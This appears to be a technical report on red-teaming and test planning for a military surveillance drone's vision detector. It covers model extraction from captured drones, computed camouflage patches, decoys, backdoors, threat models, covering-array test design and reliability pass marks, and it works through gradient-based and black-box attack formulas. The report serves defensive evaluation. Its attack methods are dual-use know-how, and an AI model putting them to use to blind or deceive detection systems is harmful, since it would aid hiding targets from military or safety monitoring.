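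Black-box access may be enough to copy a model, which is called model extraction. Huckelberry and colleagues assumed an attacker who holds a small device for a short time and never reads its software. The attacker bypasses the camera, feeds 50,000 images straight into the circuit, records the label the device gives each one, and trains an ordinary model on the recorded pairs. The copies agreed with the originals on roughly four images in five, which was enough for attacks computed on a copy to work on the original. Sending the images would take between half an hour and 3.4 hours, depending on the chip, or 28 minutes at the illustrative drone's 30 images a second.

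The experiment made some things easy for the attacker. The 50,000 images came from the same dataset used to train the original model, whereas an opponent might have to use their own aerial pictures. The attack was also much weaker on a classifier that reported only whether a person was present, cutting its accuracy by at most 12.7 points. Both targets were small classifiers. A detector reveals more per image because it reports boxes and often scores, but a copy of it also has more to learn.

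Encryption protects the model file while the drone is switched off. The drone must decrypt the file to run the detector, so a drone that can start without a person present has to carry the key or a way to obtain it. A secure chip can make the key hard to extract, and tamper sensors can erase it when someone opens the case. However, a hard crash might break the sensors or cut their power before they erase the key, and a false trigger could disable a healthy drone in flight. Encryption also does not stop someone from feeding images to a working drone and recording the outputs. Preventing that requires a lock on the detector itself, such as one that needs fresh authorisation before each flight.

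These protections delay the opponent, which is useful if the unit can replace the model before the opponent has painted its trucks with a pattern that defeats it. Until the model is replaced, one lost drone puts every drone with the same detector at risk, because a pattern that works on one will probably work on the others.

The Department of Defense requires live-fire tests to include "interrogation, evasion, and extraction". Its glossary defines extraction as using AI to retrieve information from data, not as copying a model. Interrogation, defined as querying a system to obtain information, is closer to model copying but does not name it, so a test plan for the drone should do so explicitly. Testers could give a red team a drone in the condition an opponent would find it and measure how long the team takes to build a useful copy. Whatever the result, attack tests should assume white-box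 access, since nobody can be sure that a missing drone was destroyed.

### Limited power and computing

A defence also has to be small enough to run on the drone. *PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter for small devices that cleans images before they reach the model. The filter cuts an image into chunks, finds those whose pixel statistics differ from their neighbours' and smooths out the most unusual ones. Against a patch that hid people from a detector, it raised average precision from 14 to 93 per cent on one dataset.

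The filter took 0.78 seconds per image on a Jetson Orin and 1.38 seconds on the smaller Orin Nano. The drone's camera delivers about 23 images in 0.78 seconds, and each has more than twice as many pixels as the test images. Chattopadhyay and colleagues run the filter on the general-purpose processor and the detector on the graphics processor, so the two can run at the same time. Even so, the filter could not keep up with the video. They consider certified defences, which give a proven bound with each output, too demanding for such devices.

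The drone could filter only one image in 24, since a patch painted on a roof appears in all of them. An alert might come a second or two late, which is tolerable for a parked truck, but an attacker who altered only some of the images could escape the check. *AI-driven Intrusion Detection for UAV in Smart Urban Ecosystems* (2026) describes similar ways to reduce computation in software that checks drones for cyber intrusions. The software analyses occasional key frames in full and can stop early when an input seems unambiguous. Stopping early creates a new weakness, because an attacker can try to make an input look unambiguous to the first layers so that the software skips the rest.

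Developers can instead do the heavy computation during training. *ARMOR* (2026) removes backgrounds from aerial training images and adds random patches, so that the detector learns to rely on the vehicle itself. The defence then needs no extra filter in flight, but it must still work after the model is compressed. In experiments by Guesmi and colleagues, training against patches cut one patch method's success rate from 88 to 40 per cent on a 32-bit classifier. Patches made for a 4-bit model, which the training had not covered, succeeded 62 per cent of the time against the defended 32-bit classifier and 75 per cent of the time against its quantised version.

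Testers therefore need to measure robustness and speed together, on the drone's own computer with every defence switched on. Each test should run long enough for the processor to heat up and slow down, and testers should report how many images the system skipped.

### Broken links

*Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the Munich research institute fortiss, describes a mismatch between military equipment that may last decades and software that must change within days or hours. Armies have to make those changes during operations, against active opponents, and keep the safety evidence valid each time.

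A jammed or missing link can delay updates to deployed systems. Suppose a red team finds a roof pattern that hides trucks from a drone's detector, and the developer corrects the detector three days later. A drone at a forward post without a connection still runs the old version. The opponent can keep using the pattern wherever such drones fly, while headquarters may believe the problem is solved. Testers can measure the time from finding a weakness to updating the last drone, and should keep every version still in use to test new attacks on all of them.

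Unreliable communications also make remote monitoring harder. An engineer at a base might notice that one drone's confidence scores have dropped since yesterday, but only if the scores arrive. Without a link, the drop may go unnoticed until the drone lands, so the drone needs a fallback that works without outside help.

Human review needs the most link capacity because the analyst has to see the video. The images entering the detector amount to about 295 megabits a second before video compression and several megabits a second after it. A list of five bounding boxes per image, at 20 bytes a box, needs only 24 kilobits a second. On a poor link, the drone can send the boxes but not the video, so the analyst receives the detections without the images they came from.

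### Discarded evidence

David Danks, a philosopher then at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in IEEE Spectrum that relying on a person to notice adversarial attacks often fails in ISR, because there is too much data for people to examine it all. Human review is the obvious safeguard because changes that make a model mistake a turtle for a rifle rarely fool a person.

Developers could require the system to supply enough evidence with each conclusion for a person to recognise an attack. Danks has three objections. Allowing only explainable models might limit performance. Systems that do some of their processing on the sensor may not keep the original image, for example when the sensor forwards only what looks unusual. Even if the system keeps the image, people may not have time to look at it. A commander still makes the decision, but can then base it on a distorted picture of the situation.

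Danks presents an argument without measurements, and how far it applies depends on the system. People recognise a turtle, but a good inflatable tank can fool them too. His point about discarded images is strongest for missed objects. A false vehicle on the map at least gives the analyst a reason to ask for the picture. A hidden truck produces no detection, so a drone that keeps only images with detections deletes the evidence that the truck was there.

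The drone could process its video locally and still store it, sending the analyst a random sample of the images in which it found nothing. Suppose it sends one in 3,000 of these, or about 36 an hour. A hidden truck that stays in view for 30 seconds appears in 900 images, and the sample has a 1 − (1 − 1/3,000)⁹⁰⁰, or about 26 per cent, chance of including at least one of them. If ten such trucks pass separately, the chance of sampling at least one truck is about 95 per cent. The analyst still has to spot the truck in the image, and if the drone is lost, the stored video is lost with it.

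Testers can find out whether an analyst could catch the detector's mistakes by flying the system over a truck that the detector is known to miss. They then check whether the analyst received an image of the truck, or could have retrieved one in time to change the decision.

### The opponent's control of the scene

Armies want such systems most where it is too dangerous to send soldiers. As Danks points out, those are also the places where the adversary has the most control over the surroundings. The adversary can decide where vehicles stop, what covers them and when they move.

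An opponent can defeat a detector by choosing where to park, without any specially computed pattern. Suppose a drone's detector misses 5 per cent of trucks on open roads and 40 per cent of trucks beside trees. If nine in ten test trucks are on open roads and the rest are beside trees, the overall miss rate is 8.5 per cent. An opponent who parks every truck beside trees raises it to 40 per cent. Testers should therefore report results separately for each condition that an opponent can choose, and let a red team arrange some of the scenes.

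The opponent also gets feedback from strikes. If shells keep hitting unpainted trucks and never painted ones, the paint may be working. Testing a pattern this way is slow and unreliable, but it doesn't require a captured drone.

### Advantages of processing on the drone

Processing on board also removes some risks. A drone that sends all its video to a distant computer stops being useful when the opponent jams the link, and anyone who intercepts and decodes the signal can see what it is watching. A drone with its own detector can keep searching, store what it finds and send a short message when the link returns. Shorter transmissions give the opponent less time to locate the transmitter. The camera and satellite navigation can still be attacked, so testers should fly the same mission with onboard and remote processing under the same jamming and compare what reaches the analyst.

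Different drones can also carry different detectors, so that capturing one model or making one patch is not enough to defeat them all. The results of Guesmi and colleagues suggest that a different design alone gives little protection. A patch made using one classifier fooled a larger classifier from the same family 84 per cent of the time and a classifier of another design 79 per cent of the time. If a patch fooled each of three detectors 80 per cent of the time, independently, it would fool all three 51 per cent of the time. If the detectors shared weaknesses, the figure could be close to 80 per cent.

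Detectors that differ more deeply, for instance in their training images or camera type, may share fewer weaknesses. Testers can check this by making patches for each detector and trying them on all the others. That takes six sets of trials for three detectors and 20 for five, and each detector also needs its own ordinary tests.

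## Setting the threat model, test conditions and pass mark

Each extra detector, attack or weather condition adds trials, and a test team has limited flying hours. To use them well, testers first write a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows, can reach and can afford. They then choose the conditions to fly in and decide what result would be good enough.

### Writing the threat model

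In one possible threat model for the illustrative drone, an opposing battalion wants to drive twelve trucks along ten kilometres of road in daylight without any of them appearing on the analyst's map. It has recovered a crashed drone and copied the detector from its storage. Its soldiers can paint the trucks, cover them and put objects beside the road, but they cannot reach a drone's computer in flight or the company that supplies the detector. They have $20,000 and three weeks.

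The goal determines what counts as a successful attack. A pattern that hid a truck in 80 per cent of images would probably not be enough for the battalion, however impressive it looked in a laboratory, because the tracking software could still build a path from about six detections a second. If the battalion wanted the analyst to see a column that did not exist, testers would have to count false alarms instead of misses.

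The attacker's knowledge may matter less than expected. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a study from the American research organisation RAND, tested attacks on one image classifier at five levels of attacker knowledge. The classifier sorted small photographs into ten classes with 73 per cent accuracy. Accuracy fell to 8 per cent when the attacker had the model's parameters. An attacker who had the training data and the design, but not the parameters, built a stand-in model and cut accuracy to 10 per cent. Accuracy fell to 16 per cent when the attacker had only the training data, and to 15 per cent when the attacker had only the design. An attacker who had neither, and who guessed the design wrongly, still cut it to 18 per cent.

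Secrecy preserved a few percentage points of accuracy but left the classifier nearly useless, since random guessing among ten classes would score 10 per cent. However, the attack altered every pixel, which nobody can do by painting a real object. Zhang and colleagues warn that results will vary from model to model and recommend that the Pentagon repeat the exercise on its own models. For the drone, testers could give two red teams the same budget, one with the detector file and the other with only a public description, and compare the patterns they produce.

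Zhang and colleagues also tried a defence against theft, in which the owner keeps spare models and swaps one in when an opponent steals the first. They split the training data three ways to make the spares. Under the attack that had cut the full classifier's score to 18 per cent, the weaker spares scored 10 to 12 per cent. A drone unit that planned to replace a captured detector would therefore need enough data to train the replacement properly.

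Experts disagree about which access route to examine first. The most likely risks come through cyber access to the data, model, software or output, according to the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study of testing in the US Air Force. Familiar threats such as software flaws and disloyal insiders frequently outweigh attacks specific to AI. Zhang and colleagues exclude the cyber route, partly because an opponent inside the network could do worse than alter pixels. The drone's threat model also excludes it, so testers should record the omission and check that a cybersecurity team is covering that route.

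The red team stops when its budget or time runs out. If a team with the detector file, $20,000 and three weeks finds no pattern that hides a moving truck, the owner knows how much effort the detector withstood.

The time an opponent can usefully spend developing an attack also depends on how quickly the defender notices and responds. Zhang and colleagues estimate that developing a fix takes days to weeks, deploying a software update takes hours, and retraining people takes weeks. They could not estimate how long it takes to notice the attack, which depends on luck, spot checks and statistical alerts. A pattern that takes three weeks to develop is worth the effort if the defender needs two months to notice it.

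One threat model is rarely enough. A useful second case would be a patrol with $500, two days and no captured drone. A third would be a state laboratory with a year and a contact at the supplier.

### Ranking the attacks

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a threat assessment establish whether the opponent wants to interfere with the mission, what it can plausibly do to the model's output, what resources that would take, and how the defender could respond and with what resources. The ratings below are illustrative judgements that apply those questions to the battalion. Testers would revise them with intelligence about the real opponent.

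| Attack | What the battalion needs | Feasibility | Harm if it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees and camouflage nets | Nets and a suitable route | High | Parked trucks missing from the map |
| Inflatable trucks with heaters | A supplier and a few days | High | A false column and wasted ammunition |
| Jamming or false navigation signals | An electronic-warfare unit nearby | High if the unit is there | Old or misplaced detections from every drone in range |
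| Painted pattern computed from the captured detector | A specialist, a computer and trial runs | Disputed | Moving trucks missing from the map, for every drone with that detector |
| Altered images inside the drone | Access to its computer in flight | Low | Control over everything the drone reports |
| Backdoor in the supplied detector | Long access to the supplier or its data | Very low for a battalion, higher for a state | Misses at a moment the opponent chooses |

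Turning both ratings into numbers and multiplying them would push the backdoor to the bottom of the list, because a battalion cannot plant one. However, the battalion could use a backdoor that its government planted two years earlier. Testers can check the supplied model for backdoors separately and keep their flying hours for the attacks that soldiers can mount themselves.

False detections can do more harm than the table suggests. The US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system led analysts to believe the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target*. The system had access to signals intelligence and open-source data. An opponent who could cause such an error on purpose might value that far more than hiding a dozen trucks.

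### The dispute over painted patterns

Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. They argue that these attacks require too much knowledge and are too hard to deliver, and that older methods are often cheaper and more effective. In their scenario, one side searches for a valuable object with cameras, imaging radar and intercepted signals. Software combines the detections, and people review its output.

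In the camera test, researchers with full knowledge of the three target detectors put patches on a Jeep and filmed it from a drone as it drove around a remote property with dense foliage and open high desert. The patches cut detection to nearly zero in digital trials, but in the field they worked only when the drone flew low. In sample images from 100 feet (about 30 metres), two of the detectors marked the Jeep as two separate objects, which might still put a vehicle on an analyst's map. Above roughly that height, the camera could no longer resolve the pattern, and the patches stopped working.

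The radar trial used simulated corner reflectors, cheap metal shapes that send a radar pulse straight back. Reflectors on the vehicles cut a detector's mean average precision from 57 to 32 per cent. Retraining the detector on similar images raised the score back to 56 per cent. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect. A real reflector would also make a bright spot that prompts a closer look.

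The best evidence that crude methods can beat computed ones comes from a test of a system that identifies speakers by voice. The system was right 82 per cent of the time. A computed attack cut that to 70 per cent, adding static cut it to 56, and lowering the sampling rate cut it to 32. The comparison favours the crude methods, because Zhang and colleagues used a computed attack designed to fool transcription software, which is a different kind of system. The Jeep trial compared patches with no patches, so it did not measure how a patch compares with an ordinary net.

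Zhang and colleagues' argument that a patch might have to be the size of a football field applies poorly to a small drone, because it assumes an aircraft at 25,000 feet watching from up to 250 kilometres away. The number of pixels a patch fills limits its effect, and that number depends on the lens as well as the distance. A camera with tenfold magnification captures about as much detail at 300 metres as a camera without it does at 30. The defender can still exploit this limit by shrinking each image enough to blur the pattern but keep the truck recognisable. Zhang and colleagues recommend running detectors at several scales for this reason.

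At 30 images a second, a patch that worked in 99 per cent of images would still expose a moving vehicle once every 3.3 seconds on average. The other argument is that this is often enough to track the vehicle, but the exposed images may not be evenly spread. If they cluster in the few passes when sunlight strikes the paint at a certain angle, most passes would contain none.

Writers who take the threat more seriously often compare the effort of attacking an AI system with the effort of building it. Cyber attacks on AI systems often need less expertise and fewer resources than designing and training those systems, according to the European Leadership Network's *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI enabled military systems*. Zhang and colleagues can also be right, because a battalion choosing how to hide its trucks compares the price of a computed pattern with the price of a net, not with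 the cost of building the detector.

Attackers need less knowledge of the system than it seems. A captured drone can give them what they lack, and the RAND classifier's performance fell sharply even when the attacker knew almost nothing. Patches that Guesmi and colleagues made for one classifier also fooled others about four times in five.

Opponents also have time to improve their attacks. During the RAND study, other researchers published an attack on speaker recognition that needed only queries to the model. It succeeded in 70 to 100 per cent of trials when played through the air and in 34 to 68 per cent when transferred to other systems. Zhang and colleagues thought such methods might be approaching military usefulness, although the trials generally placed the loudspeaker next to the microphone in a quiet room. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, likewise describes the usual trials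 of physical attacks on cameras as having "relatively pristine control", in a text reposted as Lifeboat Foundation's *SABER Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness* (2025).

Two policy studies concern the wider consequences of attacks on military AI, so they add little to the dispute over paint. RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems*, commissioned by the UK Foreign Office and published in September 2026, uses five scenarios. It finds that attacks on AI may favour the offence, and that a state may struggle to tell an attack from an ordinary malfunction. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* draws on interviews, a workshop and scenario exercises. It argues that military AI creates no fundamentally new kind of vulnerability, but that the consequences grow as forces depend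 more on it. It lists blinding or spoofing the sensors of ISR platforms among the likely attacks, and considers people more vulnerable than data, algorithms or computing power.

Scenarios and workshops can help a defence ministry decide which threats matter, but they cannot measure how often a detector will miss a painted truck at 300 metres. The RAND trial came closer to measuring this, with one vehicle, three detectors and a few patches, but left decoys for later work. For the drone, testers should begin with trees, nets and decoys, because a sensible battalion would use those first. They should also test computed patterns, since the drone may fly low or carry a long lens, and the battalion in the threat model already has the detector.

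### Covering combinations of conditions

Twelve factors such as flight height, light and ground cover, each with five levels, give 244 million combinations, too many for any test programme to fly. But most failures may not depend on all twelve factors. If a detector misses trucks whenever low sun coincides with wet ground, any flight in those conditions can expose the problem, whatever the other ten factors are.

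For combinatorial coverage, testers choose a set of flights in which every pair of levels occurs at least once, or every triple if they want more assurance. For example, light (day or dusk), ground (road or field) and vehicle (truck or car) give eight combinations, but four flights cover every pair: a truck on a road by day, a car in a field by day, a car on a road at dusk and a truck in a field at dusk.

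The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes tables of such sets, which mathematicians call covering arrays. Two factors with five levels each have 25 pairs of levels, and one flight can include only one of those pairs, so testers need at least 25 flights to cover them all. Covering every triple of levels from three such factors takes at least 5 × 5 × 5, or 125, flights. *Combinatorial Aspects of Covering Arrays* (Colbourn, 2004) gives these lower bounds and ways of building the arrays.

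The real number is usually higher, because the same flights must cover every pair of factors. The drone's twelve factors form 66 pairs with 25 combinations each, or 1,650 in total. Each flight covers 66 combinations, one from each pair, so 25 flights could cover all 1,650 only if none repeated a combination. A classification by the Austrian research centre SBA Research shows that this is possible for at most six factors with five levels each, so the drone's plan needs more than 25 flights.

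The gap between NIST's test counts and the lower bound widens as testers require more coverage. NIST's *Table for CA(4,k,6)* gives 4,295 tests to cover every combination of settings for any four of twelve factors, each with six levels. That is more than three times the lower bound of 1,296, but far fewer than the 2.2 billion tests needed to cover every combination of all twelve. NIST's sizes are workable but may not be the smallest possible. Grömping's *Covering Arrays for Practitioners* points out that some NIST arrays are much larger than the smallest known.

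Attacks can be added to the same plan as a thirteenth factor, with levels such as no attack, a net, a decoy, a computed pattern and a random pattern of the same size. Pair coverage then guarantees that every attack is tested at least once with each flight height, each kind of ground and each level of haze. Without this, a team could easily test its patch only at the height where it works, or only at heights where it does not.

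Pair coverage leaves many triples untested. The original twelve factors have 27,500 triples of levels, and each flight covers 220, so 50 flights cover at most 11,000, or 40 per cent. A white truck on snow under low sun may be among the untested triples. Testers can add triples that concern them by hand and remove combinations that never occur, such as heavy snow in high summer.

Testers also need to fly each condition more than once. Many faults in ordinary software appear every time the right inputs occur together, so one test will find them, but a detector may find a truck in seven passes out of ten under identical settings. Testers can use a covering array to choose which conditions to fly and the pass mark to work out how many times to fly each one.

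### Checking that the data resemble the field

Testers can count combinations in a collection of images as well as in a flight plan. *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, by Kuhn, Raunak, Kacker and colleagues, describes two sets of satellite images, one of 21,151 and the other of 10,849, in which a model had to detect whether each image contained an aircraft. A model trained on the larger set lost accuracy on the smaller one, but a model trained on the smaller set showed no drop on the larger.

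A measure called set difference combinatorial coverage explains this odd result. It counts the combinations present in one set but absent from another. Suppose images from the drone's new area of operations contain 1,200 of the 1,650 possible pairs of levels, and the training images lack 180 of those. The difference is 15 per cent, and the developer knows to photograph the 180 missing pairs next. Kuhn and colleagues say that the measure could have predicted the loss of accuracy in the satellite case. However, its usefulness depends heavily on the dataset, and someone must first label every image with its light, haze and ground cover.

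NIST's *Combinatorial Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* describes this work as part of a joint project with Virginia Tech. The aim is to measure whether a test environment adequately covers the conditions a system may meet in use.

Military systems have failed for lack of such coverage. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental target-recognition program trained on data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an oblique angle. When the program was given data from another sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25 per cent of the time, though its confidence was 90 per cent. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven's accuracy was around 60 per cent overall but fell below 30 per cent in snow. Both cases are old, and developers have replaced many models since.

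Models can still fail in conditions that their training data did not cover. The National Academies give the example of a model trained without images from below-freezing weather, which will not be accurate in the cold. Slower changes, such as dirt building up on a lens or an update to the camera's software, can also reduce accuracy. In the RAND trial, one detector often labelled the Jeep a building. Its training classes had not included Jeeps, and two of the three detectors were not designed for desert.

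A developer's own test images may not expose such gaps, because they often come from the same collection as the training images. The Department of Defense therefore requires an independent test set for operational testing. Its manual distinguishes four sets. Developers train the model on the first, tune it on the second, and share the third with testers so that both measure the finished model in the same way. Testers withhold the fourth from developers, and it must have no items in common with the other three.

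The independent set must represent operational use and draw on existing scenarios, such as those for defence planning. It must also include conditions absent from training and allow for erroneous inputs. It can contain real images, synthetic ones or both, and testers must enlarge it over time. Keeping the set secret from developers matters because a developer who sees the test images can tune the detector to them, even unintentionally. After twenty rounds of adjustment against the same 500 images, a detector may score well on those images without performing well on others.

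For video, banning items that appear in both the training and test sets gives limited protection. Two consecutive images of one truck count as different items, but a detector trained on the first has practically seen the second. The drone's testers should therefore divide the data by flight, and preferably by location and vehicle too. The manual also calls for measures of how far the test set differs from the training set, and of whether it contains the combinations of features found in the field. The coverage counts above can provide the second measure.

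### Setting the pass mark

Each trial is one drone pass over a truck, and the detector succeeds if the truck appears on the map before the drone has moved on. Reliability is the share of passes in which it succeeds. To show reliability R with 90 per cent confidence, testers need n passes with no failures, where n is at least ln 0.1 / ln R. This follows from the calculation behind the 3/n rule.

That takes 7 passes for a reliability of 70 per cent, 22 for 90 per cent and 230 for 99 per cent. Raising the confidence to 95 per cent increases the numbers to 9, 29 and 299. Raising reliability from 90 to 99 per cent adds far more passes than the extra confidence does, so testers should ask whether the mission needs 99 per cent reliability.

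The right pass mark depends on what the commander is looking for. If a system detects each vehicle 70 per cent of the time and its misses are independent, the chance that it misses all twelve trucks in an ordinary column is 0.3¹², or about one in two million. It would miss a single missile launcher three times in ten. If the twelve trucks are painted with the same computed pattern, the chance of missing them all may be closer to three in ten, because whatever hides one will tend to hide the rest. A pass mark of 70 per cent could therefore be more than enough for ordinary columns and too low for painted ones. The Department of Defense asks programmes to tailor their measures to the system's requirements and the needs of the mission.

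A rule that allows no failures also rejects many good detectors. A detector with a true reliability of 95 per cent, above the required 90 per cent, has only a 32 per cent chance of succeeding in all 22 passes. Testers can allow some failures if they fly more passes. One failure in 38 passes, or two in 52, still shows 90 per cent reliability with 90 per cent confidence. The same detector's chance of meeting the requirement rises to 43 per cent in the 38-pass test and 51 per cent in the 52-pass test.

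The flying time needed rises in proportion to the number of conditions. Suppose the covering array has 50 conditions and the drone makes ten passes an hour. Showing 90 per cent reliability in each condition takes 1,100 passes without a failure, or 110 flying hours. Showing 70 per cent in each takes 350 passes without a failure, seven per condition, or 35 hours. Those 350 successes would also support an average reliability above 99 per cent across that mix of conditions. The confidence applies to each condition separately, so if the detector's true reliability were 70 per cent everywhere, about four of the 50 conditions would still show seven successes out of seven by luck.

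The pass mark also needs a limit on false alarms at the same confidence threshold. It needs a separate limit for decoys, such as the maximum share of inflatable trucks that the system can report as real.

Testers should write down the threat model, test conditions and pass mark before the first flight, including how many attempts the developer gets. A detector whose true reliability is 90 per cent has about a 10 per cent chance of completing 22 passes without a failure. With three attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once rises to 27 per cent, even without any improvement between attempts.

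## Testing the model against adversarial inputs in the laboratory

In the laboratory, testers can try thousands of attacks on stored images before any field trial. They first run the compressed version of the detector that the drone will carry on unaltered images, and record its miss rate and false-alarm rate. They then choose attacks that fit the threat model. For example, if an enemy battalion has copied the detector but can only paint or cover its trucks, testers need patches computed with full access to the model. They run each attack at increasing strength, for instance with patches that cover 5, 10 and 20 per cent of a truck's roof. If the detector has a defence, they redesign the attack to get round it.

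Testers should report the worst result, because the battalion will use the best pattern it can find. The average result can be much better. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested defences for 11 person detectors against many kinds of patch. With a defence called Zmask, the detectors' average precision was 57 per cent overall, but only 6 per cent for the worst combination of detector and patch.

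### Maximising the model's loss

A model's loss is a number that measures how wrong its output is. Developers train a model by adjusting its parameters to reduce the loss. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and changes the image to increase it. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, state the attacker's problem in a standard form:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

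Here x is the image, y the correct answer, f the model, L the loss and δ the change to the image. The norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single value in the image, and ε is the limit on it. A common limit is 8/255, which lets the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

No formula gives the best δ for a real model, so attackers search for it. The most popular method is projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps and corrects any step that breaks the limit.

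Suppose a toy detector takes as input the brightness of two pixels, a and b, each between 0 and 1. It computes z = 100ab − 47a − 30b + 16.2. Its confidence that a truck is present is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and it reports a truck if the confidence is at least 0.5. In the original image a is 0.60 and b is 0.50, so z is 3 and the confidence is 0.95. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the confidence. The attacker may move each pixel's brightness at most 0.10 from its original value, and changes it by 0.04 at a time.

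The attacker first computes the gradient. The rate of change of z is 100b − 47 = 3 with respect to a and 100a − 30 = 30 with respect to b. Both rates are positive, so darkening either pixel lowers the confidence. The attack uses only the signs of the rates, so it darkens both pixels by the full 0.04, a to 0.56 and b to 0.46.

At the new point the rate for a is 100 × 0.46 − 47, or −1, so the attacker starts to brighten a while still darkening b. The third step would take b to 0.38, below the allowed minimum of 0.40, so the attacker moves it back to 0.40, a correction called projection.

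| Step | a | b | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 1.10 |

The detector loses the truck at step 3, and the attack reaches the worst image within the limit at step 5. A one-step attack would have lowered both pixel values by the full 0.10 at once, leaving the detector's confidence at 0.67. A tester who stopped there would have concluded that the detector could withstand changes of this size.

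The drone's images contain 1,228,800 values instead of two, but software computes all the rates together in one backward pass through the model. If each step takes 60 milliseconds, three times as long as ordinary detection, running 100 steps on each of 1,000 images takes an hour and 40 minutes. Testers usually repeat the attack from several random starting points, because a search on a real model can get stuck well short of the worst image.

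### Patches

The battalion can alter only the pixels that show a truck's roof in the drone's images, but it can change those by as much as its paint allows. Li and colleagues express this with a mask M, a grid that holds 1 where the patch lies and 0 everywhere else. The attacked image is x + δ⊙M, where ⊙ multiplies the two grids pixel by pixel, and the limit on each value of δ is much larger than 8/255. A patch of 40 by 40 pixels covers only 0.4 per cent of the drone's image, but the attacker can choose 4,800 values in it.

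A pattern computed for one photograph may stop working as soon as the truck turns. Attackers therefore compute a single patch for many images at once. In a slightly simplified form, Zheng and colleagues write the objective as:

minimise E[L(f(A(x, δ, t)), y)] + λ·TV(δ)

In this formula, L usually stands for the detector's confidence in the object, so the attacker minimises it. The function A pastes the patch δ onto image x after a transformation t, such as a rotation or a change of size, and E averages over images and transformations. TV, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets how heavily the attacker penalises them. A smooth patch is more likely to work when the camera image is blurry. The attack in *ARMOR* also penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. Field trials are needed to test how well the printed pattern works outdoors.

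### Attacks without the model's internals

An attacker with black-box access can't compute the gradient but can estimate it by changing each value in the patch slightly, one at a time, and recording how the model's confidence changes. At three values per pixel, each step of the attack on a patch of 40 by 40 pixels takes about 4,800 queries, or 160 seconds at the drone's 30 images a second. Faster methods change many values at random and keep the changes that lower the confidence.

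A transfer attack needs no queries to the target model, because the attacker computes the change on a model they own and relies on it to work on the target. In *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024), images altered to fool a large YOLOv8 detector cut the mean average precision of a small YOLOv8 detector from 33.3 to 2.9 per cent, and that of Swin-T, which has a different design, from 32.5 to 8.6 per cent.

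Transfer attacks suit a threat model in which the opponent has never recovered a drone, but they are too weak a test for the battalion. The *ARMOR* experiments tested a car detector fine-tuned on 780 images from one street. Without a patch, its average confidence in cars was 0.96. A patch computed on the base model cut this to 0.36, and a patch computed on the fine-tuned detector cut it to 0.14.

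### Why detectors need their own attacks

A classifier gives one answer for each image, whereas a detector typically scores thousands of overlapping candidate boxes, discards those below the confidence threshold and merges duplicates. An attacker who wants to hide a truck has to lower the score of every box that fits it, or the second-best box will replace the best, but inventing a truck takes only one high-scoring box. These goals require different loss functions, as does making the detector give a truck the wrong class or position.

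The attack also depends on how the detector works. Some detectors first propose regions that may contain an object and then examine each region. In *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (2026), the attack on such a detector had to suppress the outputs of both stages.

Attacks written for one kind of detector need adapting before they run on another, which makes large comparisons difficult. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) therefore compares 61 detectors using only general attacks, such as projected gradient descent. The benchmark can rank detectors this way, but an attack tailored to one detector may degrade its performance more than the general attacks do. The drone's testers have only one detector to test, so they can tailor the attack to it.

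### Measuring the damage

A classifier's accuracy under attack is the share of attacked images that it still labels correctly. The nearest equivalent for the drone is the miss rate on attacked trucks. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) defines the attack success rate as the share of adversarial inputs that achieve the attacker's aim, but testers must also state which trucks they count. Suppose the detector finds 90 of 100 trucks when none carries a patch, and adding the patch hides 30 of those 90. The attack success rate is 33 per cent of the trucks that the detector could find, while the miss rate under attack is 40 per cent of all the trucks, because it includes the 10 that the detector missed without the patch.

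Average precision summarises a detector's results over all confidence thresholds. Testers lower the threshold in steps and compute recall (the share of real objects found) and precision (the share of detections that are real) at each one. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mean average precision averages it over the classes. Papers often report the drop in this score between clean and attacked images.

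A small drop in average precision can hide a successful attack, because average precision depends on the order of the confidence scores and not on their level. When the patch in the *ARMOR* tests cut the fine-tuned detector's average confidence from 0.96 to 0.14, its average precision fell only from 1.00 to 0.95, because the cars still scored higher than almost everything else in the images. At the usual threshold of 0.5, however, the detector would have missed most of them. The infrared attack also had high success rates against two YOLO detectors while their average precision fell only modestly. The drone's testers therefore need to measure the miss rate at the threshold the drone will use.

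They also need the false-alarm rate, since a patch meant to hide objects can also make the detector report objects that aren't there. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026) reports a patch for radar images that made a detector miss 41 per cent of objects and produce about one false detection per image. At the drone's frame rate, that would be about 30 false detections a second.

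Scoring robustness as a ratio can rank a weaker detector above a stronger one. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (2024) divides average precision under attack by average precision on clean images. On this measure, a detector that falls from 0.40 to 0.30 scores 0.75, and one that falls from 0.60 to 0.42 scores 0.70, although the second has higher average precision both with and without the attack.

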